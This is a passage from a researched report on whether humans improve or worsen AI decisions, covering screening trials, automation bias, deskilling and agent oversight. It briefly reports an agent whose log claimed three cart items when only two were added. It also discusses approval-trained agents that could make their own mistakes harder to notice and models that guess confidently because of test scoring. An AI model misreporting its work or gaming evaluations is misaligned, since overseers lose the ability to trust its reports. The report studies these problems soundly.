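The main measure was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. Gommers and colleagues report that the largest plausible increase was 18%, so the arrangement narrowly passed. The AI group also had fewer cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but the researchers only describe this difference and did not test it.

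MASAI cut the number of radiologists reading most scans from two to one, but at least one read every scan. The trial is good evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two without it. It doesn't show what would happen if no radiologist read the scans, or how much of the benefit came from the software marking suspicious areas rather than choosing which scans got a second reading.

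Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues went further in a trial in Córdoba, Spain. Software labeled low-risk scans as normal with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this removed about two-thirds of the scans from radiologists' workload. The number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but the recall rate also rose by about 15% and failed the test the researchers had set for it.

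All of the additional cancers and recalls must have come from the third of scans that radiologists still read with AI's help, because labelling a scan normal can't detect a cancer or lead to a recall. The automatic step could have missed cancers that a radiologist would have caught, but any such losses were smaller than the gains from the scans radiologists read.

The trial was paired, so the same scans also had the usual double reading, as OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* explains. This made the comparison precise and protected the women, but it also meant that nobody in the trial relied on the software alone for an all-clear. A programme that dropped the parallel reading would have to follow women for a couple of years to see how many cancers appeared in those the software had cleared.

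The Stockholm trial, too, could only estimate how AI would perform alone, because radiologists also read every scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to replace radiologists entirely. The review predates MASAI's result on cancers found between screenings, but that result doesn't change the conclusion, because a radiologist still read every scan in MASAI.

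In the review, software reading mammograms by itself had an average AUC of 0.89, but in a new programme it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. The reviewers couldn't explain the spread by the year or design of the studies. Software that performs as well as two radiologists in Stockholm could do considerably worse in another city, so each programme would need to test it on its own scans first.

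The Spanish arrangement still seems the most promising way to take people out of the loop in screening. It removes the radiologist only when the software rates a scan as very likely to be normal, and Agarwal and colleagues also found AI estimates most useful in such cases.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026, *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors using AI, at least in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking: questioning patients, diagnosing them, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work on its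 own by 2030.

They argue that AI already matches or beats doctors at each of these tasks, and that once it is consistently better, a doctor who checks its work will make the result worse. They base this partly on the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. They expect the gap to widen, because AI keeps improving while doctors who depend on it may lose skill.

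Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises evidence on individual tasks. In 159 simulated consultations, doctors reviewing the conversations approved of how Google's AMIE system drew out patients' complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while 20 doctors did so in 16% of a 302-case subset.

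Some of these comparisons overstate the AI's advantage. The doctors compared with AMIE had to question patients by text chat, which they weren't used to. The o3 figures come from different sets of cases. One trial did involve real patients, who were adjusting their insulin for type 2 diabetes. Those using a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those treated by their doctors. The AI may have been faster mainly because it can adjust a dose without waiting for the next appointment.

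Emanuel argued in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it will introduce more errors than they remove. The arithmetic is sound and follows the break-even rule, but nobody has measured an AI with that accuracy across the patients who walk into a clinic.

Three of the four authors have a financial interest in the field. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and also invested in Curai Health, which provides primary care with AI. His son, Neal Khosla, runs Curai. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. The article also criticises *JAMA* for publishing the piece, and for a press release that called the opinion essay a peer-reviewed study.

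Prasad, an oncologist, replied that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that the essay's central claim is plausible anyway. These interests are a good reason to check which studies the essay cites and how it describes them, but they don't make the trials wrong. Academic doctors with no stake in Curai ran several of the trials that support the same conclusion.

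### Cases that arrive complete

A more serious objection is that nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated or written cases. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol said the claim "remains unproven" for that reason. Emanuel and colleagues accept that AI needs testing in real clinics and blame the shortage of such tests on unsettled rules about approval, liability and payment.

A commenter on Prasad's post explains why written cases could bias the comparison in AI's favor. Before an AI sees such a case, a doctor has already questioned the patient, discarded irrelevant details and checked that the facts are consistent. Real records contain mistakes copied from one note to another. The commenter mentions a record that described the same patient as pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. When a trial uses clean cases, doctors have no false facts to catch, so they appear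 to add nothing.

This also applies to the trials in the table. Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not justify using AI for diagnosis without a doctor's supervision, partly because doctors had selected and summarised the information. In terms of the break-even rule, cases prepared this way lower the share of the AI's errors that a doctor can correct, and probably the AI's error rate too.

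In newer studies, AI kept its advantage over doctors even when nobody had tidied the case first. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a 2026 study of 76 real emergency patients, in which OpenAI's o1 model gave a second opinion based on the text available when they arrived. It got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors. In another study, an AI agent had to find its own information in a simulated hospital record system. It diagnosed 88% of 311 past emergency cases correctly, compared with 78% for doctors. But both studies used past cases in which doctors had already examined the patients and written about them, and neither tested doctors and AI together.

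### Better notes, same patients

Even with real patients, doing a task better may not improve their health. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* compares the essay's evidence with decades of attempts to improve hospitals. Hospitals often raised their scores on things that were easy to measure, such as following a guideline, without making patients healthier. Ranji's example is a trial in Kenya, one of the few that used a language model in ordinary care and followed the patients afterwards.

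Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested such a system in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. The staff there are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. For 52 of the staff, GPT-4o read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Another 51 worked without it. Together, the two groups saw 9,691 patients.

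*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same company's clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with an almost identical tool. In the new trial, experts who reviewed the notes were also more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so better notes don't necessarily mean they treated patients differently.

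The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a patient returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. The groups came from different mixes of clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other. After adjusting for this and for differences between officers, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

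The AI may still have prevented some treatment failures. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could have missed a smaller effect. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The AI cost about four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth paying for.

Emanuel could also find some support in this trial, because the officers often didn't fully follow advice that experts considered good. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed it fully in only a fifth of cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. The experts thought the officers' response was justified 28% of the time.

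But the AI did not treat any group of patients alone, and it could hardly have done so, because it relied on the officers to question and examine patients and type in what they found. It is also unclear whether following every warning would have changed much, since 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway.

### What the doctors' association says

The AMA holds that a doctor must stay in the loop. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the software assists. In the same week as the essay, it released a framework for doctors' work in the age of AI that makes them responsible for weighing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want to go to an emergency room and "be treated by an LLM", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Whyte also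 said Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but that medicine is more than a collection of tasks.

The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in the outcome as well. Its point about tasks is fair, since a correct diagnosis is of little use to a patient who doesn't trust it or can't follow the treatment. But this is a reason to have a person care for the patient, and that person need not approve the diagnosis. Prasad imagines AI making the decisions while a local nurse with a good bedside manner visits the patient at home. No trial has yet compared this arrangement with a doctor who uses AI.

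## Why do people fail as checkers of machines, and can their part be redesigned?

The AMA wants doctors to stay responsible for what medical software recommends, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Both assume that the overseer can tell when the machine is wrong. Engineers and psychologists doubted this long before chatbots came into use.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often saw the operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. This left the operator with the tasks designers could not automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement makes the operator's work harder, because emergencies take more skill than normal running and operators who seldom touch the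 controls lose their skills.

Bainbridge also asked how an operator could check a computer at all. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator can't redo its decisions in time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the operator's judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them. Bainbridge called this task impossible, but that goes too far, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. For example, a driver who couldn't calculate the fastest route can still see that the bridge ahead is closed.

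### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it is usually right. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people's other tasks compete with the machine for their attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and others, people flew a simulated aircraft while software watched the gauges. They missed many more of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They did much better when watching the gauges was their only job.

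Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead people to do the wrong thing or fail to act. If hospital software recommends penicillin for a patient whose chart lists an allergy to it, a nurse may give the drug anyway. If the software fails to warn about an overdose, the nurse may assume the dose is safe.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, both experts and beginners are prone to complacency and automation bias. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. They attribute both problems partly to attention, because people either don't look at the other evidence or look without taking it in. Bainbridge notes that some plants made operators keep a written log so that they would watch the instruments, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

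People sometimes accept a machine's bad advice, which is automation bias, and sometimes reject its good advice, as when they overruled an accurate AI too often in the lie-detection experiment. Both happen because people struggle to tell good advice from bad, and someone who can't tell the difference will make mistakes however much they trust the machine.

### Better AI, less effort

Some complacency is a sensible way to save time. Suppose checking a recommendation takes three minutes and always reveals any error.

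| AI's accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 in 4 | 12 minutes |
| 85% | about 1 in 7 | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 5 hours |

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School tested how people respond to this incentive. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes the experiment, in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, or no AI, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI. They spent longer on each application and were less likely to pick the AI's candidate automatically.

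It is easy to see how this could happen. If recruiters catch 60% of the errors of an AI that is wrong 25% of the time, 10% of the final decisions will be wrong. If they catch only 20% of the errors of an AI that is wrong 15% of the time, 12% will be wrong. (These catch rates are invented, and they ignore any right answers that the recruiters spoil.)

The result doesn't mean that employers should buy worse software, and Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend it. An AI that is right 99% of the time leaves errors in only 1% of cases, even if nobody checks its work. The danger is greatest with an AI that is good enough to make people relax but still makes many mistakes. Comparing the two groups of recruiters also can't show whether either group did better than the 85%-accurate AI would have done alone.

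### Losing track of what is going on

A person willing to step in may still not know enough about the situation to do so. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge "situation awareness". It covers noticing what is happening and understanding what it means.

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the program fail. People with poor awareness of the situation took longer to decide what to do next. Endsley and Kiris thought people had most likely lost awareness because they passively took in the program's results instead of working things out. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

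Bainbridge had seen the same need for involvement in industrial plants. Operators who ran a process by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine without warning can't prepare this way. Even a driver who already has both hands on the wheel may not know why the car has handed back control, so this problem is separate from slow takeover.

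Which part of the task the machine does also matters. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people worked on a simulated control task with different mixtures of human and computer control. While the computer worked, they benefited most from having it carry out the chosen actions. After it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. An employer who tested such a system only while it was working would therefore choose the arrangement that leaves people least prepared for a failure.

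### Do people lose the skill?

Deskilling happens when people lose their ability to do a task that a machine now does for them. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 worked as well as they did because the people supervising them had once run such plants by hand. Later operators wouldn't have that experience.

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients tend to prevent more cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

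The researchers looked mainly at examinations without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Skill loss seems an unlikely cause of this result, although Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* presents it as a sign of how quickly AI can erode ability. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and after the software arrived they still did 47% of their examinations without it. People seldom forget a skill within months while still using it regularly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when the software was off. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling,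 and probably easier to reverse.

The patients may also have been different. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and did 74% more examinations than before. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but couldn't adjust for every difference. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall.

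If the decline was real, it would also affect how to read trials of the software. Detection was 2.9 points higher with the software on than on days when it was off (25.3% against 22.4%), but 3.1 points lower than in the months before the software arrived. A trial that measures the person alone (*P*) only after they have got used to AI could therefore find augmentation even when performance is no better than it was before AI.

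The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only this study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent because a prospective trial found that doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. So rapid deskilling in medicine is possible but far from established.

There is better reason to expect skills to fade over many years. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

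People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. In an Anthropic trial, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. They then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The trial covered one short task, so it can't show whether the gap would last.

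### Approving an agent's work

AI agents give people far more to check than a program that suggests a diagnosis does. An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job. Mitchell and colleagues argue that to follow it properly, a user would have to read its written reasoning, see which tools it picks and what instructions it gives them, and notice when it changes its plan. The agent produces all this faster than anyone can read it, and the user is usually trying to get other work done.

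Agents therefore ask for permission only at certain steps, but the requests soon become routine. Suppose a user gets 100 requests a day and 1 in 1,000 would do serious harm. The user will see about one harmful request every two working weeks and approve roughly 999 harmless ones in that time. The approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe is unsurprising, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that people would miss some rare dangers even if they weren't tired.

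Developers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. These are reasonable ways to save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests catch only the errors somebody thought to test for.

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an agent's work get less practice at doing it themselves, so they become worse at judging it and approve more of it without understanding it. Companies often train AI on users' approval, and a tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training could therefore favour agents that make their own mistakes harder to notice.

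This account is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' descriptions of their own experience. Nobody has followed a group of overseers for long enough to show the whole process. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise.

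Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people check an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a technology company gave the agent three tasks at once. When it had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium, 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong, even though people could follow and correct its work. In another task, someone ordering a pizza read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed this, although the cart contained only two.

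The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it (g = −0.65 for time), but they were hardly more accurate (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). In an earlier test of three designs, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Each study had 12 people, so these figures are rough, but they give little reason to hope that showing people more of an agent's reasoning will make them good at checking it.

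### Do pilots cause crashes or prevent them?

*Automation*, a study of how people use automated decision aids, recounts how the belief that human error causes most air accidents led the aviation industry and its regulators to automate more and more of flying. Estimates usually put the share of accidents that involve human error at 70% to 80%.

The share of accidents caused by pilots can rise without pilots getting any worse. Suppose an airline industry has 70 accidents a year, 50 from mechanical faults and 20 (29%) from pilots' mistakes. If engineers then prevent 45 of the mechanical accidents, pilots' mistakes will cause 20 of the remaining 25, or 80%.

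The label "human error" can also hide what the machine contributed. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) describes China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The crew relied on the autopilot, became disoriented and fell 30,000 feet. The same crew then pulled out of the dive and landed the aircraft, and everyone on board survived. Bainbridge had warned two years earlier that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control.

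In 2008 a faulty unit on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent false readings to the flight computers, which twice pitched the nose down. More than 100 people were hurt, but the pilots regained control and landed. The statistics list this as an accident with a technical cause, and nothing in them reflects the pilots' part in bringing several hundred people down alive.

Most problems that pilots step in to handle never lead to accidents. A working group advising the US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2013 that pilots dealt with an equipment malfunction on about a fifth of normal flights. Most of these malfunctions were surely minor, and automation could have handled some of them, so this is not a count of crashes averted. But even if only 1 in 10,000 of these malfunctions would have ended in a crash without a pilot, pilots would be preventing 20 crashes per million flights, more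 than ten times the actual accident rate.

Nobody knows how many accidents pilots prevent, so it is unclear whether removing them would make flying safer. Flying is also a favourable case for human oversight, because airlines spend heavily on keeping pilots able to intervene, and few employers do the same for people who check software.

### Asking a second person

One way to avoid the problems of advice is not to show people the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

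The researchers used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI, worked out the decision the procedure would have produced, and compared it with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

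The advantage comes from how the two methods settle disagreements.

| When person and AI disagree | Share of all cases | Person with AI advice ends up right | Second person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly stuck to their first answer, whether or not it was right. A second person has no first answer to defend, and so sides with the AI much more often. Using a second person gains about 7.8 points when the AI is right (21 × 0.37) and loses about 4.3 when it is wrong (13 × 0.33). At these rates, it gives a net gain as long as the AI is right in at least 47% of disagreements, and here the AI was right in about 62%.

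The table also casts doubt on the popular proposal that people should record their own answer before they see the AI's. This stops the AI from influencing the first answer but may make people reluctant to change it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's analysis first.

Beating advice is not the same as beating the AI. The procedure overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all their errors are independent, the two people improve on the AI alone only if

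*a* < *h*² / [*h*² + (1 − *h*)²]

| Accuracy of each person | AI alone is better if its accuracy is above |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

Real errors overlap, so the true limits are probably lower. In the datasets where advised people did worse than the AI alone, the procedure narrowed the gap. It worked best when people were competent at the task. When they could barely do better than guessing, as in spotting fake hotel reviews, advice with explanations could work better than the procedure.

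The extra accuracy also requires more labour, because the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. An employer could limit the expense by using junior staff for the first judgement and an expert to settle disagreements with the machine. The first person also gets regular practice without the machine, which may help preserve skill, although the study couldn't test that. No one has yet run the procedure live in these settings, where a second person who knew about the disagreement might behave differently.

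### Checking fewer cases

Another remedy is to have the AI handle the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a person. The reviewer in the break-even example corrects half of the AI's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Suppose the AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 40 of those errors are among the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest.

| | Cases checked | Errors left |
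|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer checks everything | 1,000 | 73 |
| Reviewer checks the 200 least certain | 200 | 38 |

The same person makes the result worse by checking every case but improves it by checking only a fifth of them, because 1 in 5 of the selected cases contains an error. Frequent errors should also make it easier to stay alert, and reviewers may prefer checking selectively. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades.

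The idea has some experimental support. The image-classification experiment found synergy when the AI handed over the cases a person was predicted to classify better, and the Spanish screening trial used a version of the rule. But the rule depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. In the example, ten errors get through because the AI's confidence in them was high, and even a careful reviewer could not catch those. The reviewer may also do worse on the uncertain cases if they are hard for people too.

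A related remedy is to give people and AI separate parts of a job. The pooled studies found better results with this arrangement, but the evidence is tentative, and some divisions work badly. In the 1999 control experiment, people and the computer did worse when they drew up the list of options jointly than when either did it alone. Having the computer carry out the actions worked well until the computer failed. A division of labour therefore needs testing during failures as well as in normal operation.

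### Practice, feedback and planted errors

The oldest remedy is to give people regular turns at doing the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impractical. Experiments support part of this. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists returning control to the operator from time to time among the well-understood ways to prevent complacency. Airlines use simulators to maintain pilots' skills, and Sellen and Horvitz note that instructors routinely add faults so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand.

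This is less certain to work for people who supervise AI. The Polish doctors worked without the software on many days, and their detection rate still fell, though perhaps for other reasons. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American there is no established solution to deskilling. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular practice without AI, based on earlier research, but they haven't tested it on people who oversee agents.

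The evidence that feedback helps is stronger for watching a screen than for checking AI. Periodic feedback reduced the decline in attention during a monitoring task, but the evidence that it improves people's use of AI comes from comparing different studies. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. This would provide feedback where it otherwise takes a long time to learn the right answers, and an employer could give people a break or more training when they start to miss the planted errors.

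Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling people in advance that a few errors will be planted might avoid this. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked harder when they knew their AI was often wrong, so a little less trust could help. It could also lead people to reject more of the AI's right answers, and an employer would have to measure both effects. Planted errors would also let managers monitor their staff, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that employers would use the results to judge people's performance.

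All of these remedies take working time. Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely practise on real faults. If a failure would happen too fast for any operator to respond, Bainbridge thought the response had to be automatic. If the automatic response couldn't be made reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the company shouldn't build the plant.

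## What errors do machines make instead?

A mammogram program applies the same cut-off to its thousandth scan as to its first, and an AI agent works as well at 3 a.m. as at noon. Machines this consistent can still be wrong, and AI gets less accurate as a job grows longer, even though it doesn't tire.

### Longer tasks

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, has measured this for software tasks. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. This doesn't count the AI's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

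METR fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task and *k* is how steeply success falls off, one can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*]

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets. All four models date from April 2026 or earlier.

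| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, though the intervals overlap so much that either ranking could be wrong. The 80% horizon matters more to an employer who plans to use the work unchecked.

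Even 80% is a low standard for most jobs. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success shows nothing about reliability and that nobody has figures for 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring 99% would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Extrapolating from the curve gives a rough estimate. For Mythos Preview, *k* is about 0.8, which puts the 95% horizon at about 27 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 3 minutes. These figures could be far off, but on this curve the 99% horizon is about 300 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

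METR estimates that the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days and says the 80% trend is very similar. If that trend continues, a model released six months after Mythos Preview could have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person a full workday.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong, and found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve a horizon. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

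### From test tasks to office work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most office work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed real research tasks inside the company. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

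In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear requests and faulty tools.

That is far below the three hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview, but METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert might finish up to ten times faster. A job that takes the expert 16 minutes might therefore count as more than two hours on METR's scale. The messiness of real work probably explains the rest of the gap. An employer should test an agent on the firm's own tasks before relying on either figure.

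### Longer documents

Giving a model more to read can also make it less accurate. For *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues hid a fact in a text and asked a question that shared no key words with the fact, so a model couldn't find the answer by matching words. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly when the text was short and 69.7% when it was 32,000 tokens long, or roughly 24,000 words.

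Long inputs can also make language models less accurate after they have found the right passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tested five models on mathematics, coding and questions about texts. Accuracy fell by between 14% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could repeat all the relevant information perfectly. It fell even when the added material was mostly blank space.

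Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and may handle much longer texts. The problem is also quick to remedy. Mackworth's observers needed half an hour's rest to recover, but an employer can start a fresh copy of a model at once and give it only the pages it needs. This works less well if the error is a contradiction between page 3 and page 300, because no copy will then have both pages.

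### Confident guesses

When a language model lacks a fact, it often makes one up and states it as confidently as a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average (0.2 − 0.8), and "I don't know" would score higher.

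In OpenAI's results for two of its small models, both now old, accuracy was similar but error rates were very different. On a test of obscure facts, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1% of the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52% of the time. Ranking them by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini is far better for a person who has to check the answers, because the questions it declines show them where to look.

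Repeating the question is a poor way to find these errors. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks it always failed are beyond its ability, even unlimited attempts would solve only about two-thirds of the total. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts per task would solve 98%.

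### The same fault in every copy

People also have gaps in their knowledge, but different people have different gaps. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims to decide. It could give one claim to each of 100 clerks, who each have an independent 5% chance of making a mistake. Or it could apply one automatic rule to all 100 claims, with a 5% chance that the rule is faulty and gets every claim wrong.

| | 100 clerks | One rule |
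|---|---|---|
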